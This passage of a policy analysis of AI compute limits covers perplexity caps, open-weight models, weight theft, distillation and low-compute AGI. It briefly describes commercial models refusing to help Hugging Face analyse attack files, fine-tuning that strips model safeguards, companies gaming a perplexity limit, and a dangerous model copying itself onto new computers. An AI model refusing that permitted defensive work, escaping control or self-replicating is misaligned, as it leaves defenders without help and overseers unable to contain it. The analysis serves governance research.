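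### Whether a cap would slow the research too

If progress depends on growing compute, a cap on compute should slow it, and Gundlach and colleagues think the effect could be substantial. Researchers would lose the efficiency gains that appear only at large scale. They might also overlook good ideas, because an improvement that matters enormously in a large run can look modest in a small one. Conversely, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

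Even without this effect, a cap would slow progress at the frontier. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale of ability. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would still add about 0.3 points a year if training compute were held constant, though the figure could be from 0.1 to 0.5. Freezing compute would remove a bit less than half of the progress, and more if Gundlach and colleagues are right.

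However, a cap on individual training runs would not restrict most research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the other 90% going into experiments. Developers could use those experiments to improve their data and reinforcement learning, neither of which obviously requires ever larger runs. Slowing this work would require separate controls on research.

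There is less reason to think that a cap would slow followers down as they catch up. They can copy ideas that someone has already tested at scale, and many of these ideas have not yet reached everyone who could use them. A small hidden site also could never have used most of the savings in computing power that a cap would prevent.

### How long a limit lasts

Suppose a dangerous model takes R FLOP to train today and a secret project can perform D FLOP before anyone finds it. After t years the requirement is R/g^t. The project can meet it when R/g^t equals D, which gives

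t = ln(R/D) ÷ ln(g).

The table shows the answer in years for three examples. The last is from the first section, where two servers have three months to train a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall, g | 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP (10-fold) | 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP (100-fold) | 10^26 FLOP to two servers (2,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
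| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Even a large safety margin adds little time if g is high, because t depends on the logarithm of the margin. If the computing power needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, making a limit ten times stricter adds only one year.

A limit based on the largest sites that might escape detection already has a small margin. In a year, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s can do between a seventh and a third of GPT-6 Astra's estimated computation. If g is 10, such a site would have to wait six to ten months before it could start a year-long run to match GPT-6 Astra. If g is 3, it would have to wait one to two years.

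Policymakers should consider the fast end of the range as well as the best guess. On Ho's 80% interval, a 100-fold margin lasts between 1.2 and 6.6 years. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, a government that wants a 90% chance of acting in time has to be ready within 1.2 years.

Better chips shorten these times further. If the compute available to a secret project grows by a factor h each year, the formula becomes t = ln(R/D) ÷ ln(gh). The post on GPT-2's cheap copy cites 30% annual growth in FLOP per dollar. With h at 1.3, a 100-fold margin lasts 3.4 years instead of 4.2 if g is 3, and 1.8 years instead of 2.0 if g is 10. Better chips help a project limited by money or electricity, but not one that has to stay below 16 H100-equivalents, because that limit already adjusts for chip speed.

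At very small scale, better chips may matter more than better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for runs of about 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms give perhaps a 20-fold gain in a decade, compared with 32-fold from chips improving at the pace of Moore's law.

The formula is only as good as several assumptions behind it:

- **The rate is the same at every scale.** If it drops to 1.5 a year for small runs, a 100-fold margin lasts 11 years.
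- **The secret project has the best methods available.** If it is a year behind, the limit lasts about a year longer. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, but people change jobs and other developers publish.
- **Someone knows R.** In practice nobody does, so the starting point could be off by more than a factor of 10.
- **The project starts from nothing.** Adapting a powerful model that already exists takes much less computation.
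- **The rate stays constant.** A wholly new method could cut the requirement suddenly, and AI systems that do research could speed up the whole trend.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI research is already speeding itself up. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been increasing. That is below the threshold, but the data are too poor for the result to be very reassuring.

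### Lowering the limit on a schedule

To keep the permitted level of ability constant as methods improve, an authority would have to divide the limit each year by g, the factor by which the computing power needed for that ability falls annually. If g is 10, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would become 10^24 after one year and 10^23 after two.

Each reduction would make the limit harder to enforce, because fewer chips would be enough to break it. Breaking a limit of 10^27 FLOP within two years takes about 16,000 H100s, which inspectors can probably find. If the limit fell tenfold a year, 16 H100s would be enough after three years. If it fell threefold a year, 16 would be enough after a little over six years. Lowering the limit on a schedule would keep it covering the same abilities, but it wouldn't make small projects easier to find.

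A fixed schedule could also be badly wrong. If the authority assumed a factor of 10 a year and the true figure was 3, the limit would be 11 times too strict after two years, or 11 times too loose if the figures were reversed. Regular reviews would be better, but reviewers would need to know how much compute recent models took. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain and would like companies to publish the figures. Companies could do this at once, and it would probably narrow the range of estimates more than further analysis of the existing data.

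### Limiting ability instead of compute

A limit on what models can do would not need adjusting as methods improve. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed one possible measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gives the pieces that actually follow the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its loss is

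loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

and its perplexity is e raised to that number. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better. Developers usually measure this after pretraining, on text that the model has not seen before.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his proposal to use perplexity as a shared metric. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

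A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the general idea. They want companies to limit how far AI may exceed human ability and to require safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

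OpenAI's figures show why a compute limit alone might miss a lot of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The figures don't separate better methods from bigger training runs, so they can't be used to update g. But a perplexity limit would pick up the change whatever its cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who considers it much better than a compute limit for this reason.

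Developers can also forecast perplexity before a training run and watch it fall during pretraining, so they could stop before crossing a limit. With most benchmarks, they would learn that a model had crossed the limit only after it existed.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, the most serious being that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Those scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If so, the 22-point difference is larger than the 17-point difference between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, which scores 166 according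 to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

A limit on pretraining would therefore give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter. Since −ln p is very large when p is close to zero, a few such words would greatly raise the model's average, and it would appear to be below the limit despite being very capable. An inspector who looked at individual errors would notice this trick, but a company could spread its deliberate mistakes more subtly.

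Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and does not correspond to any specific danger. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a simple version of the limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. One alternative is Dean and Larsen's cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, which would also cover reinforcement learning and the search for better methods.

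A limit on ability would have to cover models that companies use only internally, because inspectors who tested only released products would miss them. Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 notes that the November model scores well above the company's best public model.

Testing a model takes far less hardware than training it, so inspectors could check whether a model exceeds an ability limit without a large computing cluster. But they would need access to the model, and a secret project would not provide it. Governments would still have to find such a project through its chips, buildings or people, and better training methods would keep reducing the number of chips it needed.

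## What can be done with little computing power once a powerful model exists?

A limit on training helps only until someone trains a dangerous model. After that, other people can adapt the model or copy some of its abilities. Barnett noted that they can also run it on a few chips, instead of the tens of thousands needed for training.

Training a large language model takes far more computation than using it, mostly because training involves far more text. Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than a word. If a model uses N of its weights for each token, training takes about 6N FLOP per token, only three times the roughly 2N needed to generate text. But developers train large models on trillions of tokens, while a user may need a few thousand for an answer or a few million for a long task.

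### Running a copy

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Its weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, a common way to save memory (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Anyone can download the model from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

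Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used to train K3, the model that K3.1 Pro builds on. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* guesses that the company has computing power equivalent to several thousand chips of the H100's generation. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens (an assumption for illustration), its training took 6 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Five thousand H100s would need three to four months for that.

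Running K3 takes much less hardware, though estimates vary. 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimates that 64 chips would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw 45 kW. That setup makes sense for a company with many users, but a single server is enough to run one copy. 实况网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) describes a test in which one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips handled ten long requests at once. Nvidia's engineers also ran K3 on eight similar GB300 chips, where it wrote about 224 tokens a second for each user, far faster than anyone can read (杨, *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理*, 2026).

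Even the 64-chip setup would be too small for satellites, aircraft or electricity records to detect. It would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored hardware, but a smaller setup could stay within it. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, slightly too little for K3.1 Pro at 4 bits. Sixteen H200s compute no faster, so they would be within the treaty's limit, and they have about 2.2 terabytes, which is probably enough. Rahman's proposed memory cap would cover those H200s, but not the eight H200s that 字母榜 says are enough for GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model with 753 billion weights.

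### Keeping the weights from getting out

The weights of a closed model are valuable to thieves for the same reason, and they are quick to copy. A 1.4-terabyte file takes about 31 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

The developer can slow the theft by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 130 days, giving security staff more time to notice it. The limit is hard to apply to computers that serve millions of customers, because the model's answers have to leave those computers too. Thieves can also shorten the transfer by compressing the weights heavily first, according to research Barnett cites.

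If the thieves share the weights with only a few people, the authorities may still be able to stop the weights from spreading further. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, the authorities have no realistic chance of doing so. The remaining controls apply to the hardware and to the people who use the model.

### Fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, usually on examples of a particular task. The table applies the 6N formula to K3.1 Pro. The last column assumes 40% utilisation and enough memory.

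| Training | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning run | 100 million | 6 × 10^19 | 3 hours |
| Larger fine-tuning run | 1 billion | 6 × 10^20 | 1 day |
| Draft treaty's limit on further training | 160 billion | 10^23 | 6 months |
| Training from scratch (assumed) | 30 trillion | 2 × 10^25 | 90 years |

Memory is often a tighter constraint than speed. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) estimates that training all of K3's weights requires holding tens of terabytes of data in memory at once, far more than 16 chips can hold. Methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones need much less memory. A small group could therefore adapt K3 to a task but would struggle to retrain it thoroughly.

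Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can undo this training. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining can disable an open-weight model's safeguards, and that it is uncertain how well developers can make safeguards resist tampering.

A developer can also try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's later training because it planned to release the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. The model failed twice as often but kept most of the skill. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so removing data may work better for abilities that depend on rare facts.

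Further training can also make a model more capable in general. In Kimi's launch announcement, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training compute. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. Moonshot has a large company's hardware, so this is better evidence of how much an existing model can improve than of what someone with two servers could do.

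No practical limit on training compute can cover a training run that uses sixteen chips for one day. Websites can remove modified models that people publish, and cloud companies can refuse to fine-tune a model for a forbidden purpose, but neither measure stops someone working privately on their own server. Governments have a better opportunity before release, when they could require developers to test how dangerous an open-weight model is after experts have tried to remove its safeguards.

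### Distillation

Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, not its weights. K3's answers cost $15 per million tokens at launch, which 快刀青衣 puts at about a third of the price of closed models with similar abilities. A billion tokens would cost $15,000 from K3 or about $45,000 from a closed model. Based on the table's figures, training a model like K3.1 Pro on that many tokens would take about a day on sixteen H100s.

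Distilling a new model from scratch would be much more expensive. Ten trillion tokens of a closed model's answers would cost about $450 million at the same prices. Small developers are more likely to use distillation to teach a particular skill to an existing open-weight model.

The company that sells the answers can still check who its customers are, look for accounts that send unusually systematic questions, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. It would almost certainly notice someone buying ten trillion tokens, but it could easily miss a billion tokens spread over many accounts.

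Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

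Distillation seems to be one of several factors behind the progress of Chinese open-weight models, although outsiders cannot measure how much each contributes. Moonshot says in its Kimi K3 announcement that a new design and better training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. That is the company's own figure, and some of the better data could itself come from distillation. American efforts to stop distillation have reportedly helped delay Z.AI's next large model, which suggests that distillation matters. If it stopped altogether, Chinese open-weight models would probably fall further behind but keep improving.

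### How far open-weight models trail

The usual way to measure the gap is to find out when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka did this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

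Other measures give similar lags for general ability and somewhat longer lags for hacking. The table includes estimates from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (published by Epoch AI), and the UK's AI Security Institute (reported in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026).

| What the estimate covers | Lag | When |
|---|---|---|
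| General index, best open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 months | December 2026 |
| General index, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 6 months | December 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average (Mozilla) | 4 months | September 2026 |
| Length of tasks that models can complete (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Cyber abilities (AI Security Institute) | 4–7 months | July 2026 |
| Cyber abilities (Barry) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

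The gap in cyber abilities has narrowed from the six to ten months that the AI Security Institute measured between January and September 2025. The gap in general ability shows no such clear trend. Raschka finds that Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

These figures understate how far open-weight models trail the best existing models, because they leave out the stronger models that leading companies have not released. An average score also hides large differences between tasks. K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on a test of command-line work, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. On a test of rebuilding whole programs, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports 31.5% for K3.1 Pro and 65.0% for a closed model.

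*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time someone needs to switch to a new model and do harm with it. An attacker may take months to build the tools around a model, or may already have tools that work with any model. Still, the gap suggests that if a closed product had a dangerous ability, people could probably download a model with a similar ability within about half a year. Open-weight developers could prevent this by withholding that model, and a chip shortage could delay them.

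### Spending more computation on each task

A user can also get better results from a model without changing its weights, by letting it work longer on a problem or by choosing the best of many attempts. Bengio and colleagues attribute particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to longer reasoning.

The extra computation can be expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on standard tests from April 2024 until late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The paper attributed about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms, after accounting for cheaper hardware and using open-weight models to limit the effect of competition. Yet the cost of running a whole test stayed the same or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Getting the best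 available results therefore still takes a lot of hardware, even though the price of matching the previous year's results falls quickly.

Suppose a dangerous task takes 1,000 H100s one day. Sixteen H100s could do the same amount of computation in about two months. If better algorithms cut the computation needed threefold a year, then in a little under four years sixteen H100s could finish the task in one day. The price of reaching the highest scores on one science test fell faster, by a factor of 31 a year, so the wait could be shorter for the most advanced abilities.

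Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, the dangerous use may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. This monitoring would help most with urgent tasks and those that need thousands of copies at once, such as automated AI research, and much less with a task that someone can leave running on a smaller system for two months.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

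Suppose a company trains a model, recognises that it is dangerous and deletes it. Its government wants to convince a rival that the model no longer exists. During training, many groups of chips each held a copy of the weights, and the company repeatedly saved partly trained versions, called checkpoints, as backups. Inspectors can watch the company erase every copy it shows them, but they cannot show that there are no others, since an encrypted copy on a portable drive looks like any other encrypted file.

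A tamper-proof log could list every copy of the model's weights that the training software made, but someone might still reconstruct the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. The developer could do this most easily because it has the machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Deleting a dangerous model is still worthwhile because it leaves fewer copies to steal and fewer employees who can misuse one. But deletion cannot reassure a rival, so Barnett thinks the creation of such a model should at least lead to monitoring of the developer's inference and surveillance for leaked weights. Even these measures might start too late if someone had already taken a copy.

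### What monitoring inference would require

Under the draft treaty, people could keep running existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to control its use as well. Barnett says inspectors could either look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models.

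To look for forbidden work, people or software must examine what users ask. This is intrusive, and legitimate medical or security research can resemble forbidden work. Checking whether models are approved reveals less about users and, at a single large site, may well be easier than enforcing a limit on training FLOP, as Lui argued. But it would stop researchers and companies from freely modifying their own models.

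The number of places to check is a far greater burden. The world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would fill about 2,000 sites with 10,000 chips each, or 2.5 million servers with eight chips each. Many of those servers are in large data centres, where inspectors could monitor thousands at once. Governments would have to register or move the rest, and find nearly all of the hidden servers, since a single server could be enough to run the model.

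A dangerous model that could obtain computers and copy itself to them without human help would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, including shutting down the internet and destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, and warns that even these might fail.

### What still limits people who have the weights

Barnett argues that it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running a released model if it fits on an unmonitored cluster. This seems right for a single copy on a server that a competent group owns and hides, but most people who want to use a model are easier to stop.

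Serving many people takes a lot of hardware. In *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node*, Yoneda (2026) ran Z.AI's GLM-5.1 on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips and met all the response-time targets for 90 users. At that rate, a service with a million simultaneous users would need about 11,000 servers, or 89,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. Even Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions in July 2026 because it was short of computing power, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026).

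Most individuals also cannot afford to buy a server. 字母榜 puts the Chinese price of one with eight H200s at 1.88 million yuan (about $260,000). They can instead rent a server or pay a company to run the model for them. 张 (2026) reports in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* that several cloud companies offered K3 as soon as its weights came out. Such companies could check their customers' identities and block dangerous requests, though customers could look for a less careful company in another country.

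Limits on access to closed models can delay misuse for the months it takes open-weight models to catch up. They can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its platform in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' files. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware.

Cases like this help explain the opposition to restricting open weights. By 28 July 2026, 133 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, had signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights too early. 张 reports that Anthropic did not sign. Mozilla says the government debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

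The argument for open weights is strong for models whose misuse defenders can contain, but much weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe from a single hidden server. A state or a well-funded criminal group can afford sixteen chips and doesn't need a cloud company, so the only dependable way to keep such a model from them is to prevent its training or, failing that, its release and theft.

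## Could a dangerous system be built from scratch with little computing power?

Governments can prevent the training of a dangerous model only while that training takes a lot of hardware. Improvements to today's methods reduce the hardware needed each year, but a wholly different method could cut it to a few machines almost at once. Barnett calls this possibility speculative but thinks such a change would be almost impossible to reverse and could make limits on training compute obsolete.

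### What the human brain suggests

The human brain is the best evidence that a method needing little computing power could exist. It runs on about 20 watts, roughly a five-hundredth of the power used by a server with eight H100s. It also learns from far less material than a language model. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without exposure to a grammatical language even invented one together.

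Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how fast a computer must be to do what the brain does. His main method is to count the signals that pass between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between these cells, and each passes on a signal every one to ten seconds, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must perform 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second (FLOP/s).

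Carlsmith checked this range against artificial systems that imitate parts of the visual system, and against the physical limits on how much computation the brain's energy could support. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He is not a neuroscientist, and neuroscientists have not reached a consensus. His figures also assume that the computer has enough memory and the right software, and that software may be very hard to create.

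The figures are for the computing power needed to run a brain. Multiplying them by the length of a childhood, eighteen years or about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, gives a rough estimate of the total computation needed to train one. The table assumes 40% utilisation, as in the first section.

| Speed of the brain | Computation in 18 years | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | 10 days | 24 minutes |
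| 10^14 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 months | 4 hours |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 years | 39 hours |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 280 years | 5 months |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^29 FLOP | 3 million years | 4,500 years |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain does about a fifth as much computation during childhood as training DeepSeek-V3 took, and about 1/1,600 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A training run of that size would fall below the draft treaty's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, but it would still need permission. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a critique of predictions that AI will suddenly take over, gives a similar range, 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP for thirty years of life.

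The hardware for running a brain-like system may therefore already be common, but nobody has a method for building one. Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. A single H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so if Carlsmith's central figure is right, Moravec was roughly right about the hardware.

### Byrnes's argument for a very cheap method

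Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks a machine could manage with less computing power than Carlsmith's central figure. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) uses the lower estimates for the number of synapses, the signals they pass on and the operations each signal requires. He then adjusts for the fact that programming a computer to do a job directly takes less computing power than simulating the nerve cells that do it. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the multiplication. Byrnes guesses that avoiding such a simulation would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 100, and admits that he offers no justification for the number.

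He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit. That is about the speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. He gives a 75% chance that one PC with this card could run an AI with the ability of a great scientist at human speed, once people know how to build such an AI and have had a few years to make it efficient. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for an AI that had to pass an easier test was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 3,000 times higher than his limit.

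Memory is a weak point in the estimate. Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the card's memory. After a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, about four times what the card can hold, but kept his estimate at 75%. Jacob Cannell, another researcher, thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics processors because of memory. The disagreement does not matter much for enforcement, because one standard AI server can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, and satellites could not identify a site as small as one with 1,000 gaming cards.

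Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that training would also take little compute. He expects a brain-like AI to need 1,000 times less than developers used to train language models in 2022. If those models took 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, the brain-like AI would take 10^21 to 10^22. Two servers could complete that training run in 2 to 18 days, and the draft treaty's limits on training would not require permission for it.

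Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it runs more or less a single learning method that starts with almost no knowledge. The instructions for building the brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design went on to invent farming, science and space rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not found. He thinks language models lack this core and make up for it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

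Human learning also seems to require far less computation than AI training, relative to the computation used afterward. By age 20, an engineer's brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it will do in a year of work. For AI systems like today's, Byrnes cites an estimate that the same ratio might be several hundred million. If a new method were more like the brain in this respect, anyone who could run a system could probably also train one.

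Byrnes expects very little warning before superintelligence. He compares his proposed method to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more. Once a brain-like AI could do something impressive that language models cannot, he thinks superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, and at most about two calendar years. Tens of thousands of groups could then train one, so knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only slightly.

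Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that even less hardware could be enough. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably run a mind equal to a human's on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this claim, as the 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. Yudkowsky also said that human researchers might eventually get a general AI to run on a home computer from 1995, but he thought they might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close. These claims are about the ultimate limits of software, so they are little help in predicting the next ten or twenty years.

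### Why it may take much more

The figures in the table leave out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain able to learn so much in childhood. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra used both childhood and evolution as benchmarks in a 2020 study of when transformative AI might arrive. According to Epoch AI, her "lifetime anchor" assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, and her "evolution anchor" assumes it takes as much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. The evolution anchor is more than 10^40 FLOP, over ten trillion times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

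Researchers would not have to repeat all of evolution's work, because they can study finished brains and because evolution was not directed at producing scientists. But they would still have to find the learning method that evolution produced, and this is the weakest part of Byrnes's argument. He acknowledges that decades of work and billions of dollars have not revealed how the cortex learns. A small genome limits how complicated the answer can be, but it could easily encode twenty separate tricks that are each hard to discover.

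Past breakthroughs in AI have mostly brought their gains on large computers. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, for example, the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviews Cotra's forecast and finds that scaling up had mostly worked as predicted, and that the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky expected had still not happened. The forecast's largest mistake was assuming that methods would improve by about 30% a year, when Epoch AI's figure was threefold. That error is a reason not to be confident that progress will be slow, but the progress came from improving the existing approach.

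Sudden jumps in other technologies are also rare. In the 2021 discussion *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman points out that nuclear weapons were an extreme exception and came from the country with the most money to spend. Byrnes grants that jumps are rare but gives examples of cheap inventions that could have come much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These examples show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but they are less convincing as evidence that a small group could overtake the world's richest companies in a field where thousands of researchers are looking for an advantage.

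The search for a method could also need a lot of computation. Suppose each test takes 10^22 FLOP and researchers have to test 10,000 candidates. Two servers could run one test in 18 days, but would need 500 years to run them all. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish in about a month. Byrnes could reply that researchers can reject most ideas using much smaller experiments. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he also says that training that needs little computation would let them test ideas faster than they can with language models. That is an advantage if a small experiment can show whether an idea will lead to general ability.

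An early version of a new method would probably be inefficient too, and would work first on a large cluster. Developers might also combine it with language models. In either case, governments could see its abilities grow before anyone could reproduce them on a gaming PC. Byrnes disagrees because he expects a brain-like system to do nothing impressive until nearly all of its parts are in place. Whether governments would get this warning matters a great deal for policy, but no evidence so far settles the question.

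Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research aids, like programming tools and search engines. That may underrate them, because they could help find a successor that needs less computing power. That search might well take place in large data centres.

### Small models that solve puzzles

No general system trained on a few machines has appeared, but some very small models do surprisingly well on reasoning puzzles. In June 2025, the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which loosely imitates the way different parts of the brain work at different speeds. It has 27 million weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. The company reported a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a test that requires working out the rule behind a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one.

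ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, measured a score of 32% on puzzles it had kept secret. It then replaced the brain-inspired design with an ordinary transformer of about the same size, and the score hardly changed. Much of the performance came from letting the model revise its answer several times, and from training it on the example grids of the same puzzles it would later be tested on.

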